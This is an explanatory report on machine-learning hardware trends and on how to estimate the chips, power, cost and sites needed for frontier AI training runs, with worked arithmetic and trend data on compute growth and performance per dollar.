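# Machine Learning Hardware Trends and Where Frontier AI Can Be Trained

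## The quantities in a training-site estimate

Companies train large AI models on specialised processors called accelerators, or AI chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centers. NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips are all accelerators. Each generation does more arithmetic per dollar and per watt than the last. A frontier training run is one whose total computation ranks among the largest in the world at its date. The computation used in these runs grows about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. That is faster than the chips improve, so the newest sites cost more and draw more electricity than the sites they replace.

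A planner can work out where such a run could happen and who could pay for it using fairly simple arithmetic, but the units need more care than the arithmetic. NVIDIA's published speeds for a single chip differ by a factor of nearly 400 depending on the number format, and one data center can have two quite different power figures that are both correct.

### What the chips do, and what surrounds them

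A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds the network text or other data, compares its output with the right answer, and slightly adjusts each number to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), and accelerators have circuits designed for this. The main version of the H100, which NVIDIA (2022) introduced for large-scale AI, has 528 of these circuits running in parallel.

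A single chip is far too slow to train a frontier model. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations to train, which Epoch AI calculates would take a 2024 iPad Pro about 400,000 years. A single H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 8,000 years. Developers therefore spread a run over tens of thousands of chips. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must keep exchanging results to stay synchronised. This exchange takes more time as the number of chips grows, and the arithmetic circuits sit idle while they wait for data, as Epoch AI explains in a comparison of Huawei's and NVIDIA's hardware. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a real run achieves after such losses.

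The word "chip" can mean a bare piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device with several dies inside. In the finished device, a processor die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and deliver it fast enough to keep the processor busy. Both sit on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with thousands of short, dense connections. Joining these parts is called advanced packaging, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that today's leading chips rely on CoWoS, a version made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A single processor die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres (the H100's is 814), so designers who want a faster chip now put several in one package. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The parts matter to a planner because a shortage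 of any one holds up the whole chip.

After packaging, manufacturers mount the chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. An NVIDIA Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that does no AI work. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat. The site also needs storage, network switches and cables between the racks, a substation or an on-site power plant, and backup generators, which usually burn diesel.

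A figure for "the cost of the chips" depends on which components it counts as part of the chip rather than the site. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, for example, counts the processor die, packaging, memory, board and final assembly as chip costs, and leaves out network switches, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, buildings and land.

### Speed

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these that a machine can do each second. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, and a chip's performance is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. The two units are easy to confuse, partly because vendors write FLOP/s as "FLOPS". The usual prefixes are tera (10¹²), peta (10¹⁵) and exa (10¹⁸). Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an H100 can do about 2 petaFLOP/s.

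That last figure holds only for 8-bit numbers. Computers store each decimal number in a fixed number of bits, and a format with more bits is more precise but needs more storage and computation. The common formats in AI have 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the speed. Developers have moved to shorter formats as new chips supported them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database states that, to the best of its researchers' knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

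A chip can have two peak performance figures, sparse and dense. The sparse figure assumes sparsity, in which a developer sets a fixed share of a model's numbers to zero in a regular pattern so that some chips can skip those multiplications and finish sooner. The dense figure assumes that the chip does every multiplication. NVIDIA has normally advertised the sparse figure, but an estimate of training time needs the dense one because, as far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training runs do not use sparsity.

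The table compares NVIDIA's published speeds for one Rubin GPU, its newest chip, with dense figures for the H100. The H100 figures come from Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's specification page.

| Number format | Rubin, petaFLOP/s | H100, petaFLOP/s | Rubin ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 50 | not offered | – |
| 4-bit, dense | 35 | not offered | – |
| 8-bit, dense | 17.5 | 1.98 | 8.8 |
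| 16-bit, dense | 4 | 0.99 | 4.0 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format), dense | 2 | 0.49 | 4.0 |
| Full 32-bit | 0.13 | 0.067 | 1.9 |

Rubin's headline speed is 50 petaFLOP/s, but the figure for training is 17.5 in 8-bit numbers and 4 in 16-bit. That makes it almost nine times as fast as the older H100 at 8 bits, but only four times as fast at 16.

It is safer to look up a chip's dense speed than to use the common rule of thumb of halving its sparse speed. Halving works for the H100, whose sparse 8-bit speed of 3.96 petaFLOP/s is twice its dense speed, but it gives too low a figure for the 4-bit speeds of newer chips. Rubin's sparse 4-bit speed is only 1.43 times its dense speed. For the GB300 rack, from the generation before, NVIDIA lists 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 1,080 dense, a ratio of 1.33.

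Since sites contain different chips, analysts convert them all to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak performance. Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit speed:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{dense 8-bit FLOP/s per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

One Rubin GPU equals 8.8 H100e. Using the advertised 50 petaFLOP/s in the formula would instead give 25 H100e, and a buyer relying on that figure would order about a third of the chips the run needs.

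H100e is based on a chip's rated performance and leaves out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI suspects that Huawei's chips are further behind in practice than a comparison by H100e would show, because Huawei's software is less mature. H100e also doesn't account for power use or price. For example, a million H100e of new chips draws far less power than a million actual H100s.

### Power

The equipment around the chips also draws power, so a power figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes. Epoch AI separates four levels, using specifications for NVIDIA's GB200 systems. If the chips alone draw 100 megawatts (MW) at full load, the servers that contain them draw 1.53 times as much, or 153 MW, because they also hold general-purpose processors and internal connections. Switches between servers and other shared equipment multiply this by 1.14, to 174 MW. Cooling, lighting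 and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4, to 244 MW for the whole facility. The ratios differ for other hardware, but the chips often account for less than half of the site's power.

In this example, IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment, is 174 MW, and facility power is 244 MW. Dividing facility power by IT power gives power usage effectiveness (PUE), which can be an average or a peak value. Operators usually report an average over a period such as a year; Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. A planner sizing a grid connection needs the PUE at peak load, which is a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence about a site.

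In March 2026, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had two buildings in operation, which Epoch AI records at 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. A news report could give either figure as the site's power. Both figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers draw 60–80% of capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance.

### Runs and sites, sales and working chips

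By late 2026 Abilene had grown to 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100e, roughly ten times the hardware that trained Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 100,000 H100e. OpenAI did not necessarily use the whole site for one training run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that operators of the sites it ranks can run many jobs at once or divide a building among customers. AI developers also need chips for research experiments and for inference, which is running finished models for users. A site's capacity therefore limits how large a training run can fit there, but it is little evidence that anyone has attempted a run of that size.

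A large site does not imply a local AI developer. Oracle, for example, owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI names a user, with varying confidence, for only 71 of the 96 sites in its database.

Counts of chips sold can overstate the computing power available for training because they include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is in use about one quarter after its sale, but the gap can be longer. Long Yue (2026), writing in Chinese for the business news site Wallstreetcn, relayed a Business Insider report on internal Amazon documents. According to the report, Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that. It was keeping some of them in warehouses because their intended data centers had floor space but not enough power. An Amazon spokesperson said the company normally holds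 hardware near a site until the power is ready, and called this best practice.

Sales totals thus overstate the computing capacity in use. Adding up the known data centers understates it: Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

### The chain of estimation

The estimate starts with the size of the training run and ends with the site's opening date. Our example is a run the size of Grok 4's on H100s, which is well below today's frontier but has numbers that are easy to follow.

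1. Choose the training compute, *C*. Here it is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

2. Work out the number of chips, *N*, from the peak speed of one chip *p*, the utilisation *u* and the length of the run in seconds *t*:

$$N = \frac{C}{p \times u \times t}$$

With *p* at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an assumed utilisation of 40% and a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), *N* is about 73,000. Using the sparse speed for *p* would wrongly halve *N*, and the error would carry through every later step.

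3. Multiply the number of chips by the price of each to get the purchase cost. Quoted prices may or may not include the server around the chip.

4. Convert chips to power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* page for its older database of GPU clusters multiplies this by 1.82 to cover the rest of the computing equipment. That makes 93 MW of IT power, and 130 MW for the facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. On Rubin chips, at the same utilisation, the run would need about 8,300 GPUs. NVIDIA's design figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs to a 100 MW site implies about 21 MW for them.

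5. Cost the whole site. Epoch AI's model allows $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and network and $12 billion on buildings, land and utility works. The H100 site comes to about $3.5 billion.

6. Check that manufacturers can supply the chips in time, given everyone else's orders.

7. Check that the buyer may have them. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, so a country with money and electricity can still fail at this step.

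8. Estimate the time to power, which runs from approval of the project until the first chips start work. Epoch AI put construction at Abilene at around two years, while xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Frontier runs keep growing while the builders work, so a planner who wants to host one has to go back to step 1 and enter the run size expected in the year the site opens.

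## Deciding how large a training run to plan for

Every later number in the estimate scales with the size of the training run, which is also the input a planner can most easily get wrong by a factor of ten or more. Developers seldom publish the size of their runs, and "a frontier model" can mean either the model from the world's largest run or one that matches what the best models could do a few months earlier.

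### How fast frontier runs grow

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold. Developers have increased compute by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying faster chips. The cost of a run has risen more slowly, 3.5-fold a year, because chips have also become cheaper per operation.

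Researchers measure the growth of training compute by taking the models that were among the largest when released, plotting the logarithm of each one's compute against its release date, and fitting a line. The slope is the growth rate, and it depends somewhat on which models are included. In 2024, Epoch AI used the ten largest models at each date and found that compute had grown 5.3 times a year since 2010. A line with a bend in it fitted the data better and gave 4.2 times a year after 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used most of their training compute on simulated games. Including them lowers it to 3.3.

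The same study compared the trend with individual models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of four to five times a year from there gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 and 4–8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out in those months, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. Both models were in the data used to calculate the growth rate, so the match is weaker evidence for the trend than it would otherwise be. Using only data up to June 2020, the researchers got growth rates from about three to seven times a year.

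### Estimating a run that its developer has not described

The preferred method is to count the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its adjustable numbers, or parameters, takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. With *P* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is therefore

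$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, *P* is the number of active parameters.

If the developer has not published the model's size, analysts multiply chip-hours by peak speed and an assumed utilisation. If it has published neither the size nor the chip-hours, they compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding known values and found that it missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. In its database, Epoch AI gives "confident" estimates an error band of a factor of 3, "likely" ones 10 and "speculative" ones 31. The speculative entries include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3.

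In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI started from what xAI had disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how far the company scaled up from there. Epoch AI calls xAI's statements "often vague".

The frontier has very probably moved well past Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Fivefold annual growth since then would put the largest run of December 2026 near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware for such a run exists at the Abilene site, where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5. The site has about 1.02 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. If all of its chips worked on one job for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would do 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit numbers, or twice that in 8-bit. GPT-5.5 may have used far less compute.

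### From the size of the run to the number of chips

The number of chips is the training compute divided by peak speed, utilisation and time in seconds. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days at 40% utilisation therefore needs about 73,000 H100s in 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit speed, which is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it needs twice as many:

$$N = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.40 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 146{,}000$$

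The 16-bit figure is safer for planning because analysts usually quote utilisation against the 16-bit peak. Anyone who applies the same percentage to the 8-bit peak is assuming that the real speed doubles too.

The next table gives the number of H100s for the same run at other durations and utilisations.

| Length of run | 20% utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 488,000 | 325,000 | 244,000 | 195,000 |
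| 100 days | 293,000 | 195,000 | 146,000 | 117,000 |
| 180 days | 163,000 | 108,000 | 81,000 | 65,000 |
| 270 days | 108,000 | 72,000 | 54,000 | 43,000 |

Doubling either the length of a run or its utilisation halves the number of chips needed. The longer run uses the same number of chip-hours, about 351 million at 40% utilisation, so it helps a planner limited by the size of the site but does little for one who rents by the hour. Doubling the utilisation also halves the chip-hours, which lowers the bill.

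There is a limit to how long a run should last. Frontier runs have been getting longer by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI calculates that beyond roughly nine months a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. A small model reproduces the figure. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts *T* years, so that it uses the chips and methods available *T* years before that date. If the two together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, the useful computation is proportional to

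$$T e^{-gT}$$

which is largest at *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that chips improve 1.35 times a year per dollar and algorithms threefold. That makes *g* = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.40 and *T* about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs reach that length around May 2027, though the 90% interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers who want larger runs need more or faster chips.

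### Utilisation in real runs

Epoch AI takes 30–50% utilization as typical for large distributed runs. Published chip-hours for open models suggest the lower part of that range, or less. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, lists the GPU-hours behind several such models. Dividing the arithmetic used to train each model by the most its chips could have done in those hours at 16-bit precision gives about 33% for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 29% for the Swiss public model Apertus-70B, and 24% for Olmo 3.1 32B, a fully open American model. The hours may include restarts and later stages of training, so utilization was probably somewhat higher during the main run.

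Grok 4's utilization appears higher. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, and completing an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time implies 57% of the 16-bit peak. This is high enough to suspect that xAI did part of the work in 8-bit numbers, where the same speed is only 28% of the peak, or that one of the two estimates is wrong. A team building its first large cluster would be unwise to plan on 57%. At 30%, the example run needs 195,000 chips.

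Newer training methods lower utilisation further. After pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. The chips then spend most of their time generating attempts, which uses their arithmetic circuits much less. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training on H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, which suggests how little people outside the companies know about the actual figure.

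The slow part of a run dominates the average. If half of the FLOP are pre-training at 40% and half are reinforcement learning at 10%, the overall utilisation is

$$u = \frac{1}{0.5/0.40 + 0.5/0.10} = 16\%$$

and the 100-day run needs about 366,000 H100s instead of 146,000. The half-and-half split is only an illustration, but developers have been moving in that direction. Until late 2024 most language models had about 100 times more pre-training than later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which cites an estimate that reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months until it ran into the limits of available compute.

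### The final run is a small part of the work

A training-compute figure normally covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at small and medium scale, generates training data, and trains models it never releases.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to final runs. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose totals come from the documents they filed for their stock-market listings in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted each model's estimated FLOP into GPU-hours and then dollars, drawing utilisation and rental price at random from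 plausible ranges 50,000 times.

The MiniMax figure is the least certain of the three. About 40% of the company's estimated training spending is for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes the research behind them. Only OpenAI was at the frontier, so the evidence for frontier companies comes from one company in one year. The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending.

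Even so, the correction is too large to ignore, because at these shares R&D as a whole costs between four and ten times as much as the final runs. The example run's 351 million chip-hours would then be part of an R&D programme of 1.6 to 3.7 billion chip-hours. A developer that trained one such model a year and kept its chips busy throughout would need roughly 180,000 to 420,000 H100s for R&D, not counting the chips needed to serve users. The experiments can run at a different site from the final run, so the correction affects the national total more than the size of any one building.

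Actual holdings are larger still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, about 615,000. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five leading developers, but still about four times the 146,000 H100s that the example run needs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025.

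A developer's total compute needs can grow even when its final training run shrinks. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A planner who looked only at the final runs would have concluded that OpenAI needed less compute.

### The frontier, or a level others have already reached

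GPT-5 also shows that the best model need not come from the largest training run. According to Epoch AI, new reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. As a rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of training with the new techniques could match $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of training with older ones. OpenAI could not yet apply the new techniques at GPT-4.5's scale and faced pressure from competitors, so it released the smaller model. Epoch AI expected compute to start growing again once developers learned to scale the new methods. A country that wants the best model in the world should therefore still plan for runs at the top of the range.

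A developer that aims at a level others have already reached needs much less. Over time developers find better model designs, training methods and data, and reach the same performance with less computation. This is algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI puts at threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range and notes that experts disagree about how long such gains can last, especially beyond 2030. If efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year, a capability that first took *C*₀ FLOP takes, *L* years later,

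$$C = \frac{C_0}{a^L}$$

If progress is threefold a year, the compute needed to reach Grok 4's level falls from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²⁶ after one year and 5.6 × 10²⁵ after two. Uncertainty about the rate compounds, so the requirement after two years is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if progress is twofold a year and 1.4 × 10²⁵ if it is sixfold.

Data on running finished models point to a similar rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and late 2025. The fall was about threefold a year after the researchers divided out falling hardware prices and included only models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little room for profit margins. This support is indirect, because savings in running a model may not carry over to training one.

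DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of the follower's route. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, equal to 57 days of continuous use, or $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure is the rental value of the chips for the training run and excludes earlier experiments, though many people took it for the cost of developing the model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was the best open pre-trained model of its day and used a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3.

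The company's 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is larger. It has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the later stages of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) places the model three to six months behind the best models on reasoning benchmarks. Training it took about a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4, but three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Even a developer that only aims to stay a few months behind has to plan larger runs over time, because the best models keep improving.

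| Target | Training compute, FLOP | H100s for 100 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 960 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training only | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 |
| Largest run in December 2026, if the trend held | about 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 million |

### Whether following is enough

The table suggests that following the leaders takes much less compute than leading. How close a follower can stay depends on whether efficiency gains help it more than they help the leaders, since a technique that everyone adopts leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with a tenth of the compute might catch up and concludes that it probably can't close the whole gap.

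Poorer developers have no advantage in inventing better methods, because testing them at scale takes compute and richer companies can pay more for researchers. Copying works better for them. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, and DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. But leaders can copy followers too, and a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. The way MiniMax and Z.ai used their compute also suggests that copying does not remove the need for experiments. Denain and Wu expected followers to use a larger share of their R&D compute for final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

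The most promising route is to train on the outputs of a stronger model, loosely called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad set of abilities, and by much more on narrow ones. The savings shrink when the new model is much smaller than its teacher. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 83.9% and 33.8%. Distillation also depends on access to the leaders' best models, which they could keep to themselves or limit to selected customers.

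So far the gap is still measured in months. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an index of cybersecurity ability. Its score matched what closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, and Epoch AI thinks that could happen as American companies open much larger sites.

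How much a half-year lag matters depends on what the model is for. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on cyber security and national AI capability, calls a follower's system useful but points out that "by definition it lags the systems its adversaries may field". That is a serious problem for a country defending its networks against attackers with frontier models, but much less of one for a government that wants a model to handle its own languages and public services. Lu and colleagues note that such a government can adapt an open model on national data for far less than the cost of training from scratch, and keep full control of the adapted model. It would then need no pre-training run of its own.

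## Measuring what a dollar of chips buys

The example run needs about 146,000 H100s. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $3.8 billion. A planner whose site opens in 2028 will buy newer chips and needs to know how much more computation a dollar will buy by then. Performance per dollar is a chip's peak speed divided by its purchase price, adjusted for inflation. Estimates of its growth range from 26% to 49% a year. At those rates, a dollar would buy about 2 to 3.3 times as much performance after three years.

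*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of the largest machines grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, reaching an estimated $7 billion for xAI's Colossus in March 2025.

### A line through chips at their release

The older approach treats each chip model as one data point. In 2022 Epoch AI merged two GPU datasets into one covering 470 models from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, from 2006 to 2021. The researchers divided each model's 32-bit speed by its price and fitted a line to the logarithm of the result over time. They found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

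The doubling time depended on which chips the researchers included. It was 2.07 years for 26 GPUs common in AI research and 2.95 years for the 57 that offered the best value in the month they were compared. The researchers had most confidence in the figure for the full set. They suspected that AI laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, which would shorten the doubling time for AI chips even if the hardware itself was improving no faster.

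Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 accelerators, 33 of them with usable prices, and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Google rented out its TPUs rather than selling them, so Epoch AI estimated their purchase price from the rental price, assuming a 40% profit margin. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, looked only at leading data-center GPUs. The prices in that study include a share of the server, because Epoch AI divided the cost of an eight-GPU machine by eight.

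This kind of line weights a chip that sold a few thousand units the same as one that sold millions. The 2022 and 2023 studies also rely on 32-bit speed, which is a poor measure of how well a chip handles modern training. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most 32-bit speed per dollar in 2023, although NVIDIA's RTX 4090 did about ten times as much work per dollar in 4-bit numbers.

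### An average weighted by spending

In 2026 Epoch AI used its sales estimates to work out what the average dollar bought in each quarter, *Q*:

$$\text{performance per dollar}(Q) = \frac{\sum_i \text{TPP}_i \times n_i(Q)}{\sum_i p_i \times n_i(Q)}$$

Here *n* is the number of chips of type *i* that designers sold in the quarter, and *p* is the price of one. TPP, or total processing performance, is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, which puts different formats on one scale. An H100 does half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second in both formats.

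The formula averages the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by spending. Suppose buyers spend $30 billion on an old chip that delivers 1 unit per dollar and $10 billion on a new one that delivers 2. The average is 1.25. If they spend $10 billion on the old chip and $30 billion on the new one in the next quarter, the average rises to 1.75, although neither chip has changed.

Epoch AI applied the formula to 24 chips over the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025. The average grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, shows how uneven the growth was. A value of 1 is what a dollar spent on H100s bought in late 2025.

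| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Share of spending on Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, buyers spent most of their money on H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar grew 6% a year in that period. The average then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Most had moved by the end of 2025, and the average rose only 2% in the last quarter.

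The timing of an order can therefore matter more than the annual rate. A dollar spent on H100s in the spring of 2024 bought 0.89 units, while a dollar spent on Blackwell GB200s two quarters later bought 1.72. A planner with a fixed opening date should check which generation will be on sale before extrapolating the annual trend.

### The P100 and the GB300

Epoch AI also compares two NVIDIA chips, the P100 and the GB300. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs roughly $42,000, about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, calculated from unrounded figures.

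Epoch AI rates the GB300 at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, but this overstates the gain for training runs that use 8-bit numbers. The GB300 does 15 petaFLOP/s in dense 4-bit numbers, which is a TPP of 6.0 × 10¹⁶. In 8-bit numbers its TPP drops to 4.0 × 10¹⁶, and it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At a price of $42,000, only the 4-bit figure produces Epoch AI's rating, and the 8-bit performance per dollar is about 1.55 times the H100's.

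The difference is almost a billion dollars on the example run. The run needs about 58,000 GB300s if they are 2.5 times as fast as H100s, and at $42,000 each they cost $2.5 billion. Dividing the H100 bill of $3.8 billion by 2.33 gives an estimate of $1.6 billion.

The same choice affects the measured trend. Refitting Epoch AI's 12 quarters with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers the estimated growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. The average for late 2025 falls from 2.32 to 1.91, no higher than the previous quarter's.

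### Why the two methods disagree

| Estimate | Chips | Doubling time, years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, all GPUs | 470 | 2.46 | 33% |
| 2022, GPUs common in AI research | 26 | 2.07 | 40% |
| 2022, best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 26% |
| 2023, AI accelerators | 33 | 2.1 | 39% |
| 2024, leading data-center GPUs | not stated | 2.6 | 30% |
| 2026, weighted by spending | 24 | 1.7 | 49% |
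| 2026, with the GB300 at 8 bits | 24 | 2.1 | 40% |

The spending-weighted rate is close to the 2023 estimate for AI accelerators if we use the GB300's 8-bit speed. The agreement is partly luck, since the 2023 study used 32-bit speeds and covered 13 years, but it suggests that chips did not suddenly start improving much faster in 2023.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI's series covers three years, little more than one generation of chips, and it starts in a flat stretch and ends just after a jump. Had it stopped in mid-2024, it would have shown 6% growth a year. The interval of 36% to 66% reflects scatter among the 12 quarters and is of little use for predicting the next three years. The older studies cover several generations, so their estimates depend less on when any one jump occurs.

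For a purchase several years away, 30–40% a year is a reasonable central range for training, and 49% is better treated as an optimistic case. The chips for the example run cost $2.5 billion using GB300s in 2025. For the same run in 2028, they would cost about $1.1 billion at 30% growth, $0.9 billion at 40% and $0.7 billion at 49%.

### Transistors, design and shorter numbers

Manufacturers keep fitting more transistors, the switches that make up a circuit, onto each chip. In the 2023 study, Epoch AI found that transistor counts doubled every 2.9 years, while 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. On a logarithmic scale, the extra transistors could account for about four-fifths of the gain in speed. Manufacturers fit almost all of the extra transistors by making them smaller, since die area grew only slightly. Clock speeds, the rates at which circuits step through their work, did not change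 significantly.

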